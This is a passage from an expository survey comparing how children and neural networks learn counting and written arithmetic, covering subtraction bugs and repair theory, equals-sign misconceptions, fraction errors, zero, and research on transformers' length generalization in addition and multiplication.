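Reading one symbol at a time is not enough for a network to count past the practised numbers. Chang and Bisk also tested newer recurrent designs, which simplify the update so that training can run in parallel. With a single layer and a shifted start, the best scores were 96% for S4, 29% for RWKV and 8% for Mamba. More layers helped, but often unreliably. With two layers, Mamba's best run scored 99.9% and its median run only 49%. The researchers suspect the simpler update is too restricted to keep an exact count.

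### Networks that learn the next number

Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, studied a smaller part of the problem. They trained simple networks to take a number from 0 to 98 and output the next one. Each network trained on a random four-fifths of the pairs and was tested on the rest. Most of the test numbers therefore lay between numbers the network had practised, which made the test easier than counting past the end of the list.

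Their first network had a separate unit for each number, like a child who has memorized the count list. It got every training pair right but every test pair wrong. This failure is unavoidable. For example, 38 is the right answer only for 37, so a network trained without that pair never learns to answer 38. This is another form of Marcus's objection about untrained units.

The second network received the tens digit and the ones digit separately. It could now learn something about 37 from 36, 27 and 47, and its test score rose to 24%, or about five numbers in 20. Its accuracy on the training pairs fell to 93%. The network had the digits it needed but mostly failed to combine them.

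Inside this second network, the signals for a number and its successor were usually similar, but less so when the successor began a new ten, as with 29 and 30. The signals changed in roughly the same direction at each of these steps, from 9 to 10, from 19 to 20 and so on, so the network had found some of what the steps have in common. When Gupta and Varma introduced the numbers 20 at a time, the network became more accurate on small numbers as they added larger ones. But it never learned the numbers from 81 to 99 well, even with extra practice.

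### Counting in numerals

A model from October 2026 got much further. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer entirely on artificial sequences that had nothing to do with numbers or language. A different small random program generated each sequence, so the model could predict the next symbol only by working out the pattern from the symbols so far. They then froze the model's weights and gave it the numerals from 2 to 99,999 in order, separated by commas. It had to write each numeral with only the earlier ones to learn from.

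The model learned to write the next numeral, but some steps took longer than others. Going from 436 to 437 changes one digit. Going from 439 to 440 requires a carry, because the 9 becomes 0 and the digit to its left goes up by one. Going from 499 to 500 requires a carry across two nines. The model got steps without a carry exactly right by the time it reached three-digit numbers, steps with a carry across one nine by four-digit numbers, and steps with a carry across two or more nines by five-digit numbers.

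Carries are rarer, which could explain the model's whole delay in learning them even if they are no harder to learn. This is suggested by a count of how many examples of each step the model had already seen.

| Step | Numerals by which the model was exact | Earlier examples in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | Three digits | 88 |
| One carry | Four digits | 90 |
| Carry across two or more nines | Five digits | 99 |

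In each case the model had seen about 90 to 100 examples before it reached the numbers it got exactly right, so it may have learned each kind of step separately, at about the same rate. A learner that understood place value would not need a separate set of examples for a carry across two nines, because that is the ordinary carry done twice.

Children and the model both manage the steps within a decade before the step from a number ending in nine, but their difficulties with that step often differ. An English-speaking child who stops at 29 often lacks the word "thirty", which she can't reliably work out from "three" and has to remember. Many children can continue as soon as someone tells them the word. The model already has the symbols it needs, since 3 and 0 have both appeared in earlier examples, but it has to change two digits at once and has few examples of this to learn from.

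The two kinds of difficulty also change differently as numbers grow. A child who has learned the names of the decades can use them again after "one hundred", so 129 should cause her no new trouble. The model has to make a rarer kind of step at 199, and an even rarer one at 1,999. English speakers mark those changes with words such as "two hundred" and "two thousand".

The similarity between children and the model also does not extend to what the numbers mean. With 8,192 labelled examples, the model could tell which of two three-digit numerals was larger 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% when they differed by only a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare. But the model's counting test, like the question about blicky-seven, covers only what comes next in a list and has no equivalent of the frogs in the box.

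## Where children's written arithmetic breaks down

Children work out much of the count list for themselves, but someone usually has to show them how to subtract on paper. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that a typical American school spreads about ten new lessons on subtraction over three years, starting when children are about seven. Each lesson usually introduces one new aspect of the method and then drills it (*On the Representation of Procedures in Repair Theory*), so a child can easily meet a problem that needs a step she hasn't learned yet. She could stop or guess, but often she uses a definite but incorrect method to get an answer.

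Take 304 − 107. The child can't take 7 from 4, so she has to borrow, but the next column has a 0 in it. She should go on to the 3 and make it a 2, which turns the 0 into a 10. Then she takes one from the 10, leaving 9, and turns the 4 into 14. Now 14 − 7 is 7, 9 − 0 is 9 and 2 − 1 is 1, so the answer is 197. Children also reach other answers:

| What the child does | Answer to 304 − 107 |
|---|---|
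| Borrows correctly | 197 |
| Borrows from the 3 but leaves the 0 unchanged | 107 |
| Turns the 4 into 14 without taking anything from another column | 207 |
| Turns the 0 into 9 but leaves the 3 unchanged | 297 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 203 |
| Writes 0 wherever the top digit is too small | 200 |

All five wrong methods are among the 89 that researchers had found in children's subtraction by the time Brown and VanLehn published *Repair Theory* (1980). Brown and VanLehn call such a method a bug, after the errors in computer programs. Saying that a child has a particular bug predicts which problems she will get wrong and every digit of her wrong answers.

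A single answer is not enough to identify a bug. A child who writes 203 may never borrow, or she may borrow normally and swap the digits only when she would have to borrow from a zero. On 52 − 17, the first child would answer 45 and the second would correctly answer 35. The researchers therefore concluded that a child had a bug only if it accounted for her answers on a whole test.

### Repair theory

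Brown and VanLehn wanted to explain why children make these errors and not other possible ones. In their account, a child follows the procedure she has until it calls for a step she can't carry out, which they call an impasse. A computer program would halt there, but the child makes a change, called a repair, that lets her keep going.

Suppose a child has learned to borrow by taking one from the next digit, but has not learned what to do when that digit is 0. At 304 − 107 she has several possible repairs:

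- She skips the step she can't do and carries on. The 4 still becomes 14, and she gets 207.
- She does the same step one column further left, on the 3, and gets 107.
- She goes back to the units column and tries to manage without borrowing. She still can't take 7 from 4, so she has reached a second impasse. If she now swaps the two digits, she gets 203.
- She gives up on the problem.

These repairs, which are skipping a step, going back, and trying the same thing somewhere else, are ways of getting unstuck in almost any task, not just subtraction. In the theory, children don't look ahead when they choose a repair, so it can lead to another impasse. But they do reject a repair that would immediately produce something that looks wrong, such as a gap in the middle of the answer.

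To test the theory, Brown and VanLehn wrote correct subtraction as 12 rules for a computer. They removed rules one at a time, to represent what a child might not have learned, and applied every repair at each impasse that followed. They did not remove an ordinary rule while keeping a special case of it, since a child is unlikely to know how to borrow from 0 without knowing how to borrow from 5.

This produced 33 procedures. One was correct, 21 were known bugs, and 10 were methods that nobody had yet seen a child use. The remaining procedure was absurd because it borrowed correctly but worked out only the units column. When the researchers first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, so children's work confirmed several predictions within three months.

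The theory still left 68 of the 89 bugs unexplained. Brown and VanLehn could roughly double the number it explained by adding nine special conditions that trigger a repair, such as the top digit being 0. They didn't adopt this version, because they had picked the conditions to fit the known errors and could have fitted almost anything in the same way. The evidence was also limited to finished answers. They hoped to detect repairs as pauses in the middle of a problem, but had not yet measured any.

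### How common the errors were, and how long they lasted

VanLehn reports how many children in one of the original studies had a stable bug, meaning they seemed to use the same faulty method throughout a test.

| Grade | Stable bug | No bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 27% |

The third-grade figure is high partly because some of the younger children had not yet had all the lessons. But about one fifth-grader in eight still had a stable bug.

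When the researchers retested children with stable bugs two days later, many had the same bug, and some children had the same bug in tests six months apart. Others switched bugs within days, or even in the middle of a test, without any new lesson in between. Repair theory explains this switching, which would be hard to understand if a bug were simply a bad habit. The gap in the child's knowledge stays the same, but she fills it in different ways. Under the theory, a child might switch between 207 and 107, which come from two repairs of the same impasse, but she would have no reason to switch from either of them to an unrelated error. Brown and VanLehn predicted this pattern when they had only anecdotal evidence for it, and VanLehn later found it.

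The same repair can also become permanent. VanLehn suggests that a child may learn from her own repair just as she would from a teacher's example, and add it to her procedure. If a teacher or a friend shows her what to do at the same point, she can learn the right step instead. The impasse then helps her learn, because it marks exactly where the new step belongs. VanLehn presented this part of the theory as speculation and had not tested it.

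### What two-column problems leave open

Some errors come from the examples a child has practised. All the textbooks used by the children in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19. In these problems, the next column to the left is also the leftmost column. In 365 − 109 they are different columns, and a child who borrows from the leftmost one gets 166 instead of the correct answer, 256.

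Six of 375 children with bugs consistently borrowed from the leftmost column. Their rule is a real-life version of quus, since it gives the same answer as the correct rule on every problem in the training range. VanLehn takes the error as evidence that children learn procedures more by generalizing from worked examples than by following what the teacher says, because no teacher would tell a class to borrow from the leftmost column.

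He also proposes that children don't settle on either rule at first, but remember the column to borrow from as both next to the current one and leftmost, and reach an impasse when no column fits both descriptions. One child's test paper shows three responses to this impasse. The child skipped the step of taking one from another column on three problems, borrowed correctly on two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven.

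In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, VanLehn (1985) thinks children learn from explanations which features of an example to generalize.

### The equals sign as an instruction

Children also learn something unintended from the way teachers and textbooks write sums. Karen Falkner, Linda Levi and Thomas Carpenter (1999) asked American schoolchildren to fill in the blank in 8 + 4 = __ + 5. The answer is 7, but in each grade from first to sixth, at most about one child in ten got it right. Most wrote 12, the sum of the numbers before the equals sign, or 17, the sum of all three. None of the 145 sixth-graders answered correctly, although they could surely add 8 and 4.

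Treating the equals sign as an instruction to write the answer works for problems like 8 + 4 = __, which make up most of these children's practice. Mickey and McClelland's *A neural network model of learning mathematical equivalence* cites a count from one American second-grade textbook. Of the problems with an operation on one side and a blank for the answer on the other, about 91% had the operation on the left.

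The psychologist Nicole McNeil argues that this narrow practice causes the difficulty. From hundreds of similar problems, children learn that the operation comes first, that the equals sign comes just before the answer, and that they should add up all the numbers they see. The better they learn these patterns, the harder it is to deal with an equation that breaks them. If she is right, children should get worse at such equations for a while as they get better at arithmetic. In 2007 McNeil found that seven-year-olds did better on them than nine-year-olds. Not having learned what the equals sign means wouldn't explain why the older children did worse.

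The patterns even affect what children remember seeing. McNeil and Martha Alibali (2004) showed fourth-graders equations and, after five seconds, asked them to write the equations from memory. Children who solved such problems by adding all the numbers often moved the equals sign to its usual place near the end. They were no more likely than other children to misremember the numbers.

McNeil and colleagues (2011) then tested the explanation by changing the practice. They assigned 90 children, about eight years old, to three groups. One practised addition in the usual format, such as 9 + 8 = __, another practised with the sides reversed, such as __ = 9 + 8, and the third had no extra practice. The children who practised the reversed format came to understand equality better than those in either other group. Extra arithmetic alone can't explain the difference, because both practice groups worked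 on addition. The reversed problems still had only one operation, so the children who improved had learned something a little beyond the format they had practised.

Differences between countries are consistent with this result. Xiaobao Li and colleagues (2008) reported that about 98% of Chinese sixth-graders solved problems of this kind, compared with about 28% of American sixth-graders. They also reported that Chinese textbooks introduce the equals sign as a way to compare quantities. But mathematics lessons in the two countries differ in many other ways.

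### A network that gets worse before it gets better

Mickey and McClelland tested whether skewed practice could produce this temporary decline in a learner that starts with no rules or strategies. They trained a small recurrent network to fill in the missing number in an equation. The equations came from 55 addition facts with single-digit answers, each written in six forms, depending on which number was missing and which side the operation was on.

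The network represents each number by how many of its units are switched on, so the pattern for 4 is close to the patterns for 3 and 5. It receives an equation with a blank. Activity then passes back and forth between the parts of the equation and a shared layer of units until the network fills in the blank.

The researchers set the frequency of each form according to the textbook count. About 55% of the training problems had the form a + b = __, and only about 2% had the form a = b + __. The network learned the common forms first. Its answers to the rare form were poor and fairly random at first, and then became less accurate than guessing. Given 5 = 3 + __, it tended to answer 8, the sum of the two given numbers, or a number close to it. With further training it overcame the error, although the mix of problems never changed.

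The network learned all six forms at the same pace when they were equally common, so its bias toward the common forms came from the skew in the training problems.

The network also reconstructed equations incorrectly, much as children misremember them. Midway through training, when it was adding all the numbers, it became more likely to put the equals sign in the usual place when reconstructing the rare form. A similar network in which activity passed in only one direction didn't show this.

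The model accounted for about 81% of the variation in McNeil's 2007 results, but only after the researchers had stretched and shifted its training time to line up with the children's ages. They also trained the network on all six forms, with feedback on the right answers, and tested it on the same set of problems. Its eventual success therefore shows that it could learn the rare form from a few examples, but not that it could handle a form it had never practised. It cannot handle the equation 8 + 4 = __ + 5, which has an operation on each side, at all.

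### Fractions as pairs of whole numbers

Many children who have mastered whole numbers answer 2/5 when they add 1/2 and 1/3. They add the top numbers, then the bottom numbers, as if a fraction were two separate whole numbers. Psychologists call this whole-number bias. The right answer is 5/6, and 2/5 can't be right because it is less than 1/2 alone.

Children often fail to notice when an answer contradicts the size of the numbers involved. In 1978 a national assessment in the United States asked 13-year-olds to estimate 12/13 + 7/8 by choosing from 1, 2, 19 and 21. Both fractions are nearly 1, so the best estimate is 2, but only 24% chose it. More than half chose 19, the sum of the numerators, or 21, the sum of the denominators. The question asked only for an estimate, so a child who knew roughly how large the fractions were would not have needed a procedure for adding them.

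A child who adds fractions by adding the top and bottom numbers separately may be using a correct procedure for the wrong operation, because working on them separately is the right way to multiply fractions (1/2 × 1/3 is 1/6). Children make the opposite mistake too. To add 3/5 and 4/5, they rightly keep the 5 and get 7/5, but some also keep it when they multiply and answer 12/5 instead of 12/25. Whole-number bias, in which knowledge of whole numbers gets in the way, is the simplest explanation for the addition error. It can't explain the multiplication error, since a child who treated the top and bottom numbers separately would get the right answer.

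David Braithwaite, Aryn Pyke and Robert Siegler (2017) built a computer model that makes both kinds of mistake. It has correct rules for fraction arithmetic and overgeneralized versions of them, such as a rule for keeping the bottom number whatever the operation. It learns from practice which rules tend to succeed on problems with particular features. Its choice of rule for a new problem depends on what worked for problems that looked similar.

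The model learned from the problems in a widely used American textbook series, where fractions with the same bottom number are common in addition and subtraction but rare in multiplication and division. Two other textbook series had the same imbalances. The model therefore comes to associate equal bottom numbers with keeping the bottom number, and wrongly keeps the 5 when it multiplies 3/5 by 4/5. It reproduced many features of children's performance, including their particular difficulty with division and the way one child may use different methods on similar problems.

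This model is closer to repair theory than to Mickey and McClelland's network, because its designers gave it rules, including the faulty ones. It explains why a learner would use those rules on some problems more than others, but not where the rules come from. The model doesn't represent how large a fraction is. Its success suggests that children may often calculate without considering size either, as do the 1978 estimates. The children in 1978 did not necessarily lack methods. VanLehn mentions a study that found 68 different bugs in the addition of fractions alone.

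### Zero as a number smaller than one

Many of the subtraction bugs involve zero, but children's trouble with understanding the number itself comes several years earlier. Henry Wellman and Kevin Miller (1986) found that children between about three and seven come to understand zero in stages. They first learn to recognize the symbol and say its name, and only later learn that it stands for nothing. Even then, many insist that one is the smallest number. They usually accept that zero is smaller by about the age of six.

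The delay makes sense if children learn numbers by counting. Counting starts at "one", and adults don't point at an empty table and count "zero". The cardinal principle doesn't help either, because when there is nothing to count, there is no last word.

Yet children may know where an empty set belongs in order of size before they know where the symbol 0 belongs among the numerals. Dustin Merritt and Elizabeth Brannon (2013) asked four-year-olds to put pairs of sets in order of size, including some empty sets. The children found an empty set easier to order when the other set was much larger, just as they find 2 and 8 easier to compare than 2 and 3. This was true even of children who could order other numerals but couldn't yet say that 0 comes before 1. They seemed to treat "none" as an amount at the low end of the scale without connecting it to the symbol 0.

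By the time children learn to borrow, most have known for a year or more that zero is less than one. So a third-grader who gets stuck at the 0 in 304 probably understands zero as a quantity, and may be stuck because she knows she can't take one away from it. She doesn't see that the 0 means only that there are no tens outside the three hundreds, and that she can still get tens by breaking up one of the hundreds.

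### Missing concepts, faulty procedures or skewed practice

A missing concept helps explain why a child accepts a wrong answer, but it is less useful for explaining which wrong answer she gives. Anyone who thinks of borrowing as changing one ten for ten ones can see that 207 is wrong for 304 − 107, because the child has added ten to 304 without taking it from anywhere. VanLehn argues that most children know the steps of such a procedure but not their purposes. A child who doesn't know the purposes has no reason to prefer the correct answer, 197, to 207 or 107. Her answer depends on the steps she knows and the repair she chooses.

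Lessons that teach only the concept are a more direct test, and their results are mixed. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's short lesson on the equals sign was enough for most of the children. For subtraction, Lauren Resnick and Susan Omanson (1987) had children work through problems with blocks for ones, tens and hundreds while writing down each step. Many kept making errors on paper afterwards, including some who could now explain why borrowing works. A child can work out 8 + 4 = __ + 5 from scratch once she knows that the two sides must match. Column subtraction is a longer routine, which a child who has practised it can carry out without thinking about what it means.

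A child may also have part of a concept without using it. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow describe a child who said of 5 + 4 + 3 = __ + 3 that they had added all the numbers, but who pointed only at the 5 and the 4, whose sum is the right answer. Children whose gestures and words differ in this way are more likely than others to benefit from a lesson. It would be wrong to conclude from their written answers that they have no idea of equality.

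The evidence that skewed practice causes errors is strongest for the equals sign, because McNeil and colleagues changed the practice and children's understanding improved. For fractions, the evidence is mainly a match between textbooks, errors and a model, which suggests the same cause but doesn't rule out others. Skewed practice can also produce faulty procedures, as it does for the children who borrow from the leftmost column, and in those cases the two explanations are compatible.

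But practice can't fully explain subtraction errors. No textbook contains an example of borrowing past a zero and leaving it unchanged, so the child who gets 107 can't have copied the method from one. Brown and VanLehn conclude that children must invent such methods, and that overgeneralizing from examples isn't enough to explain many of them.

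## Where neural networks' arithmetic breaks down

A child who can't borrow from a zero gets stuck and invents a way to continue, whereas a neural network produces some next symbol whatever the problem. Its errors in long sums usually come from matching digits of the same place value or passing carries along. Both steps are easier for a child who writes the numbers in columns.

### Lining up digits and carrying

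A child who adds 99,999 + 1 on paper starts on the right. She adds 9 and 1 to get 10, so she writes 0 and carries 1. With the carry, each of the other four columns also comes to 10, so she repeats the step and writes the last 1 at the front to get 100,000.

A transformer receives the problem as a row of symbols, 99999+1=, without columns. It has to match the 1, the seventh symbol, with the fifth symbol rather than the first. When both numbers are equally long, the distance between matching digits grows with their length, from 6 places for 5-digit numbers to 21 for 20-digit ones. A network trained only on short sums has never had to match digits that far apart.

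Carries cause trouble because language models usually write an answer from left to right. The answer to 99,999 + 1 begins with 1, but the answer to 99,998 + 1 begins with 9. So the network must determine whether a carry will run through all five columns before it writes anything. It can do this without going through the columns one at a time, by finding the first column from the left that doesn't add up to exactly 9 and checking whether it adds up to 10 or more. But this search also gets longer as the numbers do.

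Long carries are rare in training data too. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so a carry runs from the units through every column in about one in 22,000 random pairs of 5-digit numbers. A network could score almost perfectly on such pairs without learning to handle long carries.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found both difficulties in leading models of 2025. They gave each model 100 sums of two equally long numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92% of the errors of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. In one kind, the model shifted one of the numbers by a few places before adding. In the other, it carried from a column that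 came to 9 or failed to carry from one that came to 10.

The shifts seem to depend partly on how digits are grouped in a model's input. GPT-5 gets them in groups of three from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. It did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no shorter group at the end.

The carry mistakes looked like independent slips. If a model misjudges each close carry with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19 columns in a random 100-digit sum are close, so a model that misjudges only 2% of them would get about a third of such sums wrong. A model could therefore mostly follow the right method and yet fail often on long sums. Such slips are harder to predict than a child's subtraction bug.

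### One digit too many

When smaller models are trained on sums up to a fixed length, their accuracy can collapse almost as soon as the sums get longer, whereas independent errors should make it fall gradually. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained language models on about 50,000 sums each and tested them on numbers a few digits longer.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
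|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

Two other models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only about a third of the sums right even within the training range, so their failure on longer sums is weak evidence about generalization. The Llama model is a clearer case because it had almost mastered 15-digit sums. Those sums fit both ordinary addition and any quus-like rule that departs from it at 16 digits, and the model's answers followed addition only up to the length of its training examples.

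The collapse doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked a method for adding. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a longer sum tests both whether the model can keep track of a longer number and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

They also examined the Llama model with probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one fact from a network's internal signals. Just before the model began its answer, the probes identified the last digit of the first number 87% of the time and the last digit of the second 98% of the time. They identified the last digit of the sum only 13% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the model got most sums of familiar length right, it must have computed that digit in a form or at a moment that this probe couldn't detect.

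The researchers then gave the model extra signals for the size and digits of each number, and trained it to keep track of columns and carries. The probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit rose to 85%. But even with this information inside the network, the model got only 27% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than those in training, and almost none beyond that.

These extra signals were one of six published remedies that Barman and colleagues tried, three of them on addition. The signals worked better for the Qwen model, raising its accuracy from 0% to 73% on numbers one or two digits longer and to 10% on numbers three or four digits longer. Another remedy replaced the usual way of reading and writing numbers with one organized by columns. It raised SmolLM's score on slightly longer sums from 16% to 59%, but only to about 1% on the longest. The Abacus scheme, which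 marks each digit with its place in its own number, was the most successful. With it, the Qwen model solved 73% of the slightly longer sums and 34% of the longest.

The researchers tested the other three remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether every number in a list is positive. They stated the method in the prompt, trained networks to write a running verdict after each number, or changed the function that transformers use to weigh symbols. Stating the method helped with short and medium lists, and writing running verdicts helped with longer ones, but accuracy still collapsed once the lists grew long enough.

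Models were also given a procedure for addition, which was to remove the last digit of each number, add the two digits and any carry, and repeat until no digits were left. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, removed the digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than always giving the same answer. Yet its final sums were often correct. For 55,900 + 40,560, the steps it wrote down lead to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it evidently didn't get that answer from the written steps. The procedure still helped this model somewhat with long numbers, raising its accuracy at 35 digits from 26% to 39%, but most of the other models did worse with it.

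### What the published remedies add

Most methods for extending addition to longer numbers deal with carrying, alignment or both. The simplest is to write the answer backwards, so that 99,999 + 1 gives 000001. The first 0 depends only on 9 + 1, and each later digit depends on its own column and the carry from the previous one, as it does for a child working from right to left. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reversed answers improved the arithmetic of Llama 2, an older language model.

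Index hints show the network which digits to align by putting the same letter in front of digits that belong in the same column. For example, 99,999 + 1 becomes a9b9c9d9e9 + e1, so the network only has to match letters. Position coupling has the same effect without extra symbols, by giving every digit in a column the same position signal.

If the network writes out its steps, which is a form of chain of thought, it can record each column's digit and carry before moving to the next column, so it never has to work out a long chain of carries in advance.

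Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) review the gains from such methods in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Transformers typically reach two to seven times the length they were trained on, and accuracy falls quickly after that.

| Task and method | Longest numbers in training | Longer numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with index hints and reversed answers | 40 digits | 100 digits, over 98% correct |
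| Addition with position coupling | 160 digits | 500 digits |
| Multiplying a long number by a short one, with written steps | 50 digits by 1 or 3 | 100 digits by 1 or 3, 97% correct |
| Multiplying two long numbers, with written steps | 10 digits by 10 | 20 digits by 15, at least 79% correct |

These gains are large, but the methods give the network part of the solution. Adding matching letters to a problem lines up its columns, which is much of what the network would otherwise have to learn. Success can also be fragile, as Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, who obtained the 100-digit result, acknowledge in the title of their paper, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*.

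### A machine that adds 5,000-digit numbers

Papazov and colleagues got much further by changing both the network and its training. Their networks trained on adding numbers of up to 3 digits and multiplying numbers of up to 5. The best ones then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers without an error in any test. The researchers chose not to test longer numbers.

The machine works on an unlimited grid, with the problem written in a row of cells. At each step, the network reads the symbol in a single cell, writes a symbol in its place, and then either stops or moves one cell left, right, up or down.

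A list of numbers, h, serves as its memory. Each symbol x that it can read has three tables of weights, A, B and C, and the network uses them as follows:

new memory = A[x] × h

scores for what to write = B[x] × h

scores for where to move = C[x] × h

The network writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. When two digits add up to more than 9, the memory has to hold the carry because nothing in the next cell shows it. The network that adds decimal numbers has only 8,227 weights.

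To produce the lessons, the researchers wrote a program that does school arithmetic on the grid. For every step of a calculation, training shows the network which symbol the program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not the program's internal state. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) compare this to students watching a teacher at a blackboard. The students can see where the chalk is and what the teacher writes, but have to work out what the teacher is keeping in mind. The later experiments used 250 such demonstrations for decimal addition and 10,000 for decimal multiplication.

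No single step in a 5,000-digit number is new to such a network, because it reads the same ten digits and needs to remember the same few facts as in a 3-digit sum. This is also why recurrent networks could count past 50 when most of the transformers could not. Two standard recurrent designs reached the same lengths as the new network on binary numbers when given the same grid and demonstrations, so the success doesn't depend on one special design.

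An earlier network, the Neural GPU of 2015, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and handled random 2,000-digit ones, but in later tests it failed on some long carries and on numbers with a repeated digit. Besides random numbers, Papazov and colleagues therefore tested every pair of full-length numbers made of one repeated digit, such as all nines plus all fours. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took 50,070,010 steps, all of which had to be correct.

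The researchers could test the networks only on numbers of limited length, so they extracted a short table of rules from each of several trained networks and proved that the tables add or multiply numbers of any length correctly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The proofs extend to the networks themselves only if each network's memory keeps matching its table however long the calculation runs. The tests support this assumption but don't prove it.

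The networks could have matched the demonstrations without learning the right rule. For binary arithmetic, Papazov and colleagues built controllers that, like quus, reproduce every possible demonstration of the trained lengths but go wrong on longer numbers, where they stop too early. Several of the larger networks had enough capacity to learn a faulty rule like this, yet about five in six of them reached the full test length. Training seems to have favored rules that keep working on longer numbers, though the researchers don't know why.

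The approach requires someone who already knows a correct method to write a program for it and record every step, whereas the Neural GPU learned from questions and answers alone. In most runs, the researchers also gave the network's memory as many numbers as their program had internal states. Each arithmetic network does only one operation and cannot process language. It is also slow because it moves back and forth between the two numbers, so doubling their length roughly quadruples the work. A child who writes one number under the other needs only about 5,000 column additions for a sum that takes the network 50 million steps.

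### A fresh page for each subproblem

The grid machine succeeds partly because it processes so little at a time. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers also generalize better when they process less at a time. The transformers had to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

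With an ordinary chain of thought, a network writes all the steps in one growing text and can look back at any of them. With recursive calls, it starts a new text for each subproblem and returns only the answer to the original text. Yang and colleagues trained both versions on the same worked examples, using the same small transformer design. Both were nearly perfect on new problems whose working was no longer than in training, but their results differed sharply on problems with longer working.

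| Length of the working, compared with the limit in training | Recursive calls | One continuous text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The lowest scores are about what guessing would give, since there are ten possible last digits. The recursive network's scores declined only when some of its individual pages were longer than any in training.

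Yang and colleagues explain the difference through a preference for short rules. They use a standard result about a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n examples. If the rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 1,000-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 7%. A network that sees the whole text can also represent the recursive rule, with a description longer by at most a roughly constant factor. Given enough examples, it should therefore do about as well on familiar kinds of problems.

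But the result doesn't cover longer problems, where the shortest rule may be the wrong one. Suppose a learner has to accept strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and trains on all strings of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the number of 0s and 1s, but it rejects 000111.

The researchers then checked whether their networks took such shortcuts. In one set of training problems, an intermediate result always happened to equal the final answer. In the test problems, the two differed. The network that saw the whole text got 7% right and gave the intermediate result 93% of the time. The recursive network got 87% right. It couldn't have learned to copy the intermediate result, because that result was not in the text it saw when it had to give the answer.

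This explains how the experiment can be consistent with Barman and colleagues' finding that accuracy still fell when the prompt included a recursive procedure. Their models had no training on that procedure and could see the whole text as they worked. The networks here trained on examples that already divided each problem into parts. The experiment doesn't show that the networks would find useful divisions themselves, and the task did not include long sums.

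### Arithmetic without zero

A network can also fail on short sums if they contain an unfamiliar number. Zeng and colleagues trained models on problems that combine two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They left out every problem in which 0 was one of the numbers or the answer. The models were still trained to write the symbol 0 at the end of answers such as 10.

The main models were the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One was first trained on a large collection of web text. The researchers had removed mathematical symbols from this text and turned most numerals into words. Others were first trained on the text with its numbers left in, or had no earlier training. After 50,000 training steps, none could solve problems with zero. Two larger models with about a billion weights also failed when the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits, to keep them from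 using arithmetic they had already learned.

The failure is understandable because nothing in the training connected the symbol 0 with what is left when two numbers cancel out, even though the problems could include examples of cancelling, such as 3 − 3 + 5 = 5. Unlike the network, a child can see an example of zero, such as an empty plate.

A few training examples with zero made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the model first trained on the filtered text solved more than 60% of the test problems with zero. With 1,024, it solved more than 90%. A model of the same size without this text training also improved, but needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Training on the text first cut the number needed by 48.5% on average.

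This fits the idea that language helps a learner acquire new mathematical concepts, as it does in Carey's account of counting. But the text still contained words such as "zero" and "nothing", and the experiment doesn't show whether the model used what it had learned about them. Training on text may also have made the model better at learning from sequences of symbols in general.

Zeng and colleagues then left out each of the other digits in turn. The models performed best without a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst without 0 or 9. In base 8, where the digits stop at 7, they performed worst without 0 or 7. The highest digit may be difficult because of its role in carrying. Or the models may place an unfamiliar digit among its neighbours, and a digit at the end of the range has fewer of them. Consistent with this second explanation, the network's internal signals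 for middle digits resembled those for more of the other digits. This is only early evidence, but it suggests that the models filled a gap between familiar numbers more easily than they extended the range.

### Long multiplication and open problems

Most of the networks in these experiments were small or built for the purpose, so we can't infer the limits of the strongest models from their failures. Long multiplication is a harder test for those models. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers on paper takes 64 single-digit products, and the carries can be much larger than in adding two numbers, where they never exceed 1. In 99 × 99, for example, the tens column comes to 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so 17 carries to the next column.

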